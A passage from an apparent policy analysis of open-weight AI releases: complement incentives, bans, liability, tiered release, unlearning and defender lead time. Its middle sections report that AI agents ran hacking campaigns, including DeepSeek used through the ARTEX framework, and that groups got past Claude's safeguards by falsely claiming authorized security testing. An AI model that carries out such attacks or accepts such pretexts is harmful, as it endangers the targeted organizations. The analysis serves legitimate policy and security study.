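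Fines can also outweigh the profit from a complement. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $200bn in sales, that is as much as $6bn, five times the $1.2bn that the 40% firm in the worked example would gain by publishing a finished model. The maximum fine depends on all of a company's sales, including chips or advertising, so it can be largest for the firms with the largest complementary businesses. A startup with few sales would risk only about €15m. But these fines are for failing to carry out the Act's duties, so a company that has done the tests and reduced the risks adequately may publish.

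Whether a government wants to stop a release is harder to answer than whether it can. China's government had reasons to let most releases continue. Xi Jinping reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI at the World AI Conference in July, according to the Trivium China Podcast episode *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, although officials were reportedly already considering export limits. The episode lists competitive models, security and control as the aims they had to balance. In its statement on the October draft, the commerce ministry promises extra help for technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so model releases are also part of China's diplomacy.

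The most obvious benefit is influence abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Alibaba's Qwen. So does a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the American order against Anthropic. Part of the attraction is that no foreign government can switch off a downloaded model. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron said that an America able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies as well as their customers, according to National Law Review.

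But this also limits the influence that China gets in return. If Singapore displeased Beijing, it could keep using the Qwen weights it already has, though it might lose technical help and access to the next version. Singapore therefore depends on China less than it would if it used a service that could be cut off the same day, but its dependence grows as the old model falls behind. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is also about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on another country's permission.

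A state can also have something like a complementary business. China leads in batteries, power generation and industrial robots, and Graylin and Rosenwasser expect it to account for about 45% of the value added in global manufacturing by 2030. Cheap models could help its factories sell more robots and devices. In the United States, free models would increase demand for American chips and cloud services. Unlike in a single firm, the model developer bears the cost while another company, such as a robot maker, gets the benefit. But a government can compensate the developer with subsidies, cheap electricity or public contracts, which could lead to a release that no company would pay for on its own.

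Governments also have reasons to restrict open releases. ChinaTalk divides the draft's controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and an open model reveals its architecture to foreign competitors. Attitudes may also change as models improve. Chinese officials could welcome the spread of a model that writes ordinary software but oppose one that can break into Chinese power stations.

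### When a ban moves the release abroad

If one country bans a release, a firm in another country can make the same capability public only if it has the chips, staff and money to train a model with that capability, even if its own government supports open models. Otherwise, the ban delays publication until such a firm exists or the country that imposed the ban changes its rules.

In June 2026, the day after the American order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license and advertised that companies everywhere could download it and run it on their own hardware. Z.ai must have already planned a release, since nobody trains a model like GLM-5.2 overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response to the order, which may be true of the marketing. Some customers may have moved to a Chinese supplier, but GLM-5.2 was still months behind the closed frontier, so it didn't replace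 what Anthropic had withdrawn or make public the abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had.

The number of countries with an open model of their own also overstates how many could replace a banned one. Singapore, the Emirates and Rio de Janeiro have models built on Qwen, which shows that they can adapt a strong model but not that they could train one from scratch. If China stopped Alibaba from publishing new Qwen weights, their next models would suffer too. Firms that train their own models, such as Mistral in France and Meta and Nvidia in the United States, would be best placed to fill the gap.

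A firm would struggle to escape a ban by moving abroad. China prevented the sale of Manus even though the company had already moved to Singapore. A developer that wanted to leave would have to take its researchers and weights with it, find computing abroad, and get past the export rules it was trying to avoid. Under the October draft, moving the weights of a listed model to another owner's servers would require a license. Leaving would be even harder for a firm with a large complementary business, because it could not take its domestic customers or factories with it.

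An American ban on strong open releases would have a limited effect on what people can download while Chinese developers publish the best open models. It could stop Meta from releasing a model, but Moonshot could release a similar one. A Chinese ban would delay public access for longer, because the strongest open models outside China were weaker in late 2026. If both countries enforced a ban, developers elsewhere would have to train a comparable model without new Chinese weights to build on, and probably with chips that need an American export license.

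## How can open-weight policy take the incentive into account?

Governments can try to make publishing a model less attractive to the firm that gains most from it, or they can help everyone else cope with the release. Neither is worth doing unless the release is harmful on balance, and a firm that publishes a model to sell more chips may still benefit other people.

### What does one more release add?

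The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a way to judge this. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open-weight models than with comparable closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models.
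- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights people can already download.

NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits. A model that gives instructions for making a poison poses no marginal risk if a search engine can find the same instructions.

President Biden had ordered the report, and NTIA received 332 public comments on the subject. The report concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, but it didn't rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks, measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and restrict releases only if the risks outweighed the benefits. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

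NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model. Its partial solution was to test the best closed models, since open ones would probably have similar abilities within months or years. In 2024 it found no model, open or closed, that helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. That finding is too old to be conclusive about the models of 2026.

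Comparing each model with what is already public can also let danger build up. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* If a rule lets each new model be 5% more dangerous than the last, the eleventh can be 63% more dangerous than the first, even though each one passed. NTIA itself warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another. Regulators can avoid the problem by also setting a fixed limit on total risk.

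### Help for defenders and help for attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyze the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the analysis with Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on their own servers, as described in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Defenders who run a model themselves can also adapt it to their own systems without sending sensitive data to anyone. The incident is a good example of how open weights help defenders, though closed developers could provide much of the same benefit by giving approved defenders a version with fewer safeguards.

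Open weights also limit the power a few developers have over everyone else. In their July letter, Nvidia and the other signatories warned that relying on a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure". Such a failure had already happened in June, when customers lost access to two models within days of their launch because of the US order against Anthropic.

But attackers can download open models too, and remove their safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of such modified models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. In a 2025 CAISI test cited by the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Openness alone doesn't explain weak safeguards, because gpt-oss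 resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as any DeepSeek model in the same study. But OpenAI's careful training doesn't protect people from users who modify the weights to remove the safeguards.

Whether a release does more harm than good therefore depends on who can make better use of the new ability, and how quickly. The best recent evidence about attackers comes from cybersecurity firms.

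### What hackers did with DeepSeek

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, had used DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM" to attack valuable targets. Software called ARTEX connected the models to hacking tools, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defense companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a person chose the targets and stepped in at important moments, while AI agents planned the attacks and ran the commands.

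CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine of the organizations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, including cases where it had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

The campaign is good evidence that AI helps attackers work faster. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a person typing by hand can enter up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. However, more commands don't necessarily mean more break-ins, and some of the break-ins depended on more than AI. To get into a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent keys from a 2022 data export that nobody seems to have replaced. In an earlier case, a hacker's DeepSeek agent failed in every attack it attempted alone, while three of his manual attacks succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese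 hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026).

It is much less clear that open weights made the difference. The reports don't establish whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used DeepSeek's online service. If it used the service, a closed DeepSeek model with equally weak safeguards would have helped just as much. ARTEX can apparently also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

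Closed models have helped other hackers. In a separate October report, CrowdStrike described four groups that mostly used Anthropic's Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays WIRED's account, says that the groups often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorized security tests. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that the least skilled group broke into government sites using Claude and 819 ready-made sets of instructions from public repositories.

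Safeguards may still slow attackers down. Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, think that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and rarely refuses, while Western models take more effort to trick. *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers told Bloomberg that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since starting to use AI. If this is right, cheap models with weak safeguards add some harm even when better closed models exist. Showing that publishing the weights causes that harm would take more evidence, such as cases of hackers who carried on with downloaded weights after a hosting company had cut them off.

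DeepSeek's existing weights will remain available whatever a government does, so the case for restricting its next model depends on what hackers could do with that model that they can't do with the current one.

### Three tests for a policy

Three questions help to judge a policy against releases that would add serious harm. Does the policy reduce what the firm most willing to publish would gain? Does it reach that firm, which may be in another country? Does it still help if somebody publishes anyway? A policy can be useful even if the answer isn't yes to all three.

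| Policy | Reduces the most willing firm's gain? | Reaches that firm? | Helps after a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release after independent testing | Yes, if the law requires it | Only where the law applies | Little, apart from warning defenders |
| Liability for harm | Yes, if the firm expects to pay enough | Only if courts can collect from it | Compensates some victims |
| Duties on cloud hosts and other complements | Somewhat | Through its sales, even from abroad | Yes, for models that need rented machines |
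| Antitrust exemption in return for scheduled releases | Indirectly, by supplying a free alternative | Through competition | Somewhat |
| Public support for safer open models | Indirectly, by supplying a free alternative | Through competition | Yes, for defenders |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Barely | Only if the firm agrees or the law requires it | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| Early access for defenders | No | It doesn't need to | Yes |

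### Testing before release

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which the safer a model proves to be, the more widely its developer may share it. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods together with specialists in fields such as biology. Developers could still release most models to everyone. For a model above the thresholds, credentialed researchers could download the weights under conditions like those of medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

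If a country restricts dangerous models to approved researchers by law, complement owners largely lose their reason to publish such models. A chip maker profits when thousands of companies build on a free model, but a few hundred approved researchers won't buy many chips. If the restriction is voluntary, any firm that ignores it can still make that profit.

Leaks are harder to prevent when more people have the weights. If 1,000 approved researchers each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The sandbox is a reasonable answer because researchers can't leak weights they never receive. But it makes some research harder, and somebody has to pay for the computing. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

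### Making firms pay for harm

Liability directly changes the release condition by raising the share of the harm that the firm pays for. In the worked example, the firm with 40% of the complement market gained $1.2bn by publishing a finished model. Suppose the release is expected to do $5bn of harm to other people. If the firm pays for 10% of that harm, or $0.5bn, it still gains $0.7bn. Its gain disappears only when it pays for 24%, or $1.2bn. The firm with 20% of the market, which gains much less from publishing, would stop if it had to pay for 4%.

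Making the firm pay for 24% of the harm would be difficult. If victims could trace half of the harm to a particular model, and the firm paid for half of the traced harm, it would pay for 25% of the total, barely enough to deter it. Tracing even half seems optimistic. In the Vapor Panda case, CrowdStrike, whose business is investigating attacks, couldn't identify one of the two models.

Liability also deters less when the harm would be a rare disaster, because a firm cannot pay more than it is worth. An expected harm of $5bn could mean a 1% chance of $500bn in damage. A firm worth $100bn could pay at most a fifth of that damage, so even if it were fully liable, it would expect to pay no more than $1bn and would still publish. A startup worth $1bn would expect to pay at most $10m. Liability therefore threatens Meta or Nvidia more than it threatens a small company that sells access to models,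 and it threatens that company even less if the company has no assets in the victim's country.

Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance before they release a model's weights. Developers would pay a premium whether or not anyone later traced an attack to their model, and insurers would want to see test results. But insurers have little experience to base a price on, so they might refuse to cover the strongest models or charge far too little.

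Supporters of open weights can object that liability is based on a release's harm without regard to its benefits. A release that causes $5bn of harm but helps defenders prevent $8bn is worth having, yet the 40% firm won't publish if it must pay for a quarter of the harm. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting liability to developers who skipped independent tests or ignored the results. Firms would then have a reason to test, and a developer of a useful and reasonably safe model could publish without risking its profits.

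### Duties on the complement

A government could regulate the complement, which is where the firm makes its money. Cloud companies are an obvious place to start because they can see who rents large amounts of computing. They could be required to check the identity of customers who rent enough to run the strongest open models, to watch for signs of attacks, and to cut off abusers.

These duties would probably reduce the gain from a release only slightly. If they cost the 40% firm a tenth of the $2.0bn it earns on its complement, its net gain falls from $1.2bn to $1.0bn. A government could have a much larger effect by closing its market to firms that publish without testing. The 40% firm would no longer profit from publishing if it lost 60% of the extra complement sales. For example, this can work on a foreign phone maker that needs customers in Europe, even if European courts have no power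 over its research laboratory. But companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large complementary business to threaten.

Duties on hosts also work after a model is published. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centers, which makes legal controls more effective. TeamT5's researchers hadn't recorded any attack that used Kimi K3 and suspected that it costs hackers too much to run. One of Vapor Panda's intrusions used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At Moonshot's price for K3, those tokens would cost $4,200 before output, which might deter a petty criminal but would be unlikely to deter a state.

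A hosting rule does little to stop hackers who can run a model on their own machines or on a cloud in another country. It could also drive away honest customers, many of whom choose open weights to keep their data private. A government could address the privacy concern by requiring identity checks only for very large rentals and not inspecting ordinary customers' work.

### Rules that reward openness

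Policy can also encourage firms to publish their models, as the EU does by exempting developers of open-source models from some paperwork. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a developer responds to such an exemption.

Their game has two players. The generalist owns a general-purpose AI model with performance α₀, and the specialist can improve it for a particular use, raising its performance to α₁. Before they start, a regulator sets a threshold θ between 0 and 1, which is how open the AI model must be to count as open source. A generalist that stays below the threshold pays a penalty p, which represents the cost of the legal duties that open models escape. The game then has three steps:

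1. The players bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue if the AI model is closed.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make it, from almost 0 for fully closed to 1 for fully open.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve it.

Openness makes improvements cheaper for the specialist and shifts hosting costs away from the generalist. But the generalist gives up revenue and has to pay for documentation and safety work. In return it gets a benefit ε for each unit of performance, which Qiu and colleagues describe mainly as reputation. If c is the cost of hosting per unit of performance, the generalist keeps its AI model closed when

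p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

The right side is what the generalist would lose by opening up just enough to meet the threshold. Suppose that δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01, and both performance levels are 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the generalist opens up if the penalty is more than about 0.28. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 0.70. But a closed AI model earns the generalist only 0.49, so it would withdraw from the market before the penalty got that high. (This keeps the revenue share fixed, whereas Qiu and colleagues let the players bargain again under each rule.)

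A generalist that responds to the penalty opens its model only as far as the threshold requires. If publishing weights is enough to count as open source, it has no reason under the rule to publish its training data too. For a weak AI model, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the generalist and the specialist, because the specialist's improvements create more revenue to share. For a strong model, the rule can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty.

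A firm that sells a complementary product would have a larger ε if ε included the extra sales, so a smaller penalty would persuade it to publish. An exemption for open models therefore works like a subsidy for release, and it most easily sways firms that were already close to publishing. That is useful for harmless models, but it would be unwise to encourage the release of dangerous ones. The EU partly addresses this by denying its exemption to models with systemic risk, which helps only if regulators recognize them in time. Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks, which they acknowledge a regulator must also consider. They also analyze only one generalist, so their results can't show what happens when another firm's free model makes publishing less rewarding.

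### Supplying a safer free model

A government could use that effect deliberately by making sure a carefully tested open model is available. If the model were good enough, fewer firms would find it worthwhile to train a riskier one to give away. This would work across borders, because customers can download the safer model anywhere.

The Manhattan Institute suggests giving American laboratories an exemption from antitrust law in exchange for supplying such models. The laboratories want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and the distillation of their models. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers often choose Chinese models because American releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese licenses are also more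 generous. Among recent releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licenses, compared with 29% of the American ones.

A fixed schedule might pressure evaluators to approve a model that isn't ready. Developers would also add to the supply of weights that attackers can modify. The institute responds that no model would be released until it passes evaluation, and that the open versions can be weaker than frontier models. It admits that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratories' technology, which leaves a narrow range. A laboratory could also decline the exemption if it expected to lose more revenue than the exemption was worth.

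Governments could instead pay for the work directly. Nvidia and its fellow signatories ask for public investment in computing for startups and researchers, and in shared data and testing tools. Most of them sell products that would benefit from this spending, so the public should expect something in return, such as independent tests before any subsidized model is released. Özcan and colleagues want more investment in safeguards that are hard to remove.

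Attackers won't choose a free model for its safety. DeepSeek's popularity with hackers suggests that they prefer models with weak safeguards, and they can strip the safeguards from a subsidized model too. Public support for a safer model can still make it less profitable to develop the next badly protected one, and it can give defenders a good model to use. However, it has less effect on a firm that has already trained a model for its own products and only has to publish it.

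### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot and Tencent did with some hacking material. It can also try to erase particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the model's useful abilities, which is called machine unlearning. Özcan and colleagues also describe Tampering Attack Resistance, which tries to make safeguards survive further training. They consider these methods for changing trained models to be at an early stage.

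Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release conflicts less with the complement incentive than most policies do, because it preserves most of the profit. Hardly anyone buys a phone or a chip to design a biological weapon, so a company can release a model without that knowledge and still sell almost as much hardware. A government therefore faces less resistance if it requires the removal than if it bans the release. Every copy of the model also initially lacks the dangerous knowledge.

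Hacking skills are harder to remove safely, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. GLM-5.2 might have been useless to Hugging Face's staff if its developers had filtered out everything about breaking into computers. Developers could instead train a model only for defensive work, as Tencent did with Hy4. Closed developers could also offer the missing skills to defenders they have vetted. Fewer people have a legitimate use for the most dangerous biological knowledge, so removing it does less harm.

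Further training can restore the removed knowledge, but the attacker needs suitable data, computing power and expertise. Removal therefore protects better against amateurs than against a government's weapons program. Testers should try to restore the knowledge before they call a model safe.

### Slow the release or prepare for it?

Policy can use the open-weight lag, the time it takes open models to match the best closed ones, to give defenders early access. The lag was about four to seven months in 2026. During that time, the developer of a closed model can let software companies, hospitals and power companies use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. This requires cooperation only from that developer, not from the firm that later releases a comparable open model.

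It works only if defenders can act on what they find. Publishing a fix can help attackers until everyone has installed it, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Software companies can reduce this risk by installing updates automatically and temporarily withholding the details. People can also find many weaknesses without a clever model. After the Vapor Panda campaign, CrowdStrike advised organizations to replace their keys and passwords, including those in old backups, after any suspected leak, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

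The benefit of a longer delay depends on how fast defenders work and how much time they already have. They might, for example, fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months.

| Lag before the open release | Systems still vulnerable at release | If the release comes two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 7 months | 9% | 4% |
| 10 months | 3% | 1.6% |

Extending the lag by two months would protect an extra 12.5% of systems if the lag were four months, but fewer than 2% if it were ten. If defenders fixed nothing, the delay would only postpone the attacks. So slowing a release is most valuable when the lag is short and defenders are using the time to fix their systems.

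Governments also have to be able to lengthen the lag. This is much easier when one firm willing to release its weights is well ahead of the others than when several are about level, as DeepSeek and Z.ai were in October 2026. The Chinese government could have restrained both, but American and European regulators had much less influence over them. A government with so little influence improves safety more by spending money on repairing hospital computers than by banning its own developers from releasing open weights.

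The balance is different for biological weapons, because nobody can make people immune to a pathogen in days, the way a software company can send out a fix. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen. If such defenses take years to build and the lag is a few months, preparation alone will come too late. In that case, it is worth trying to delay even a release that several firms could make, and the governments involved would have to agree on the delay.
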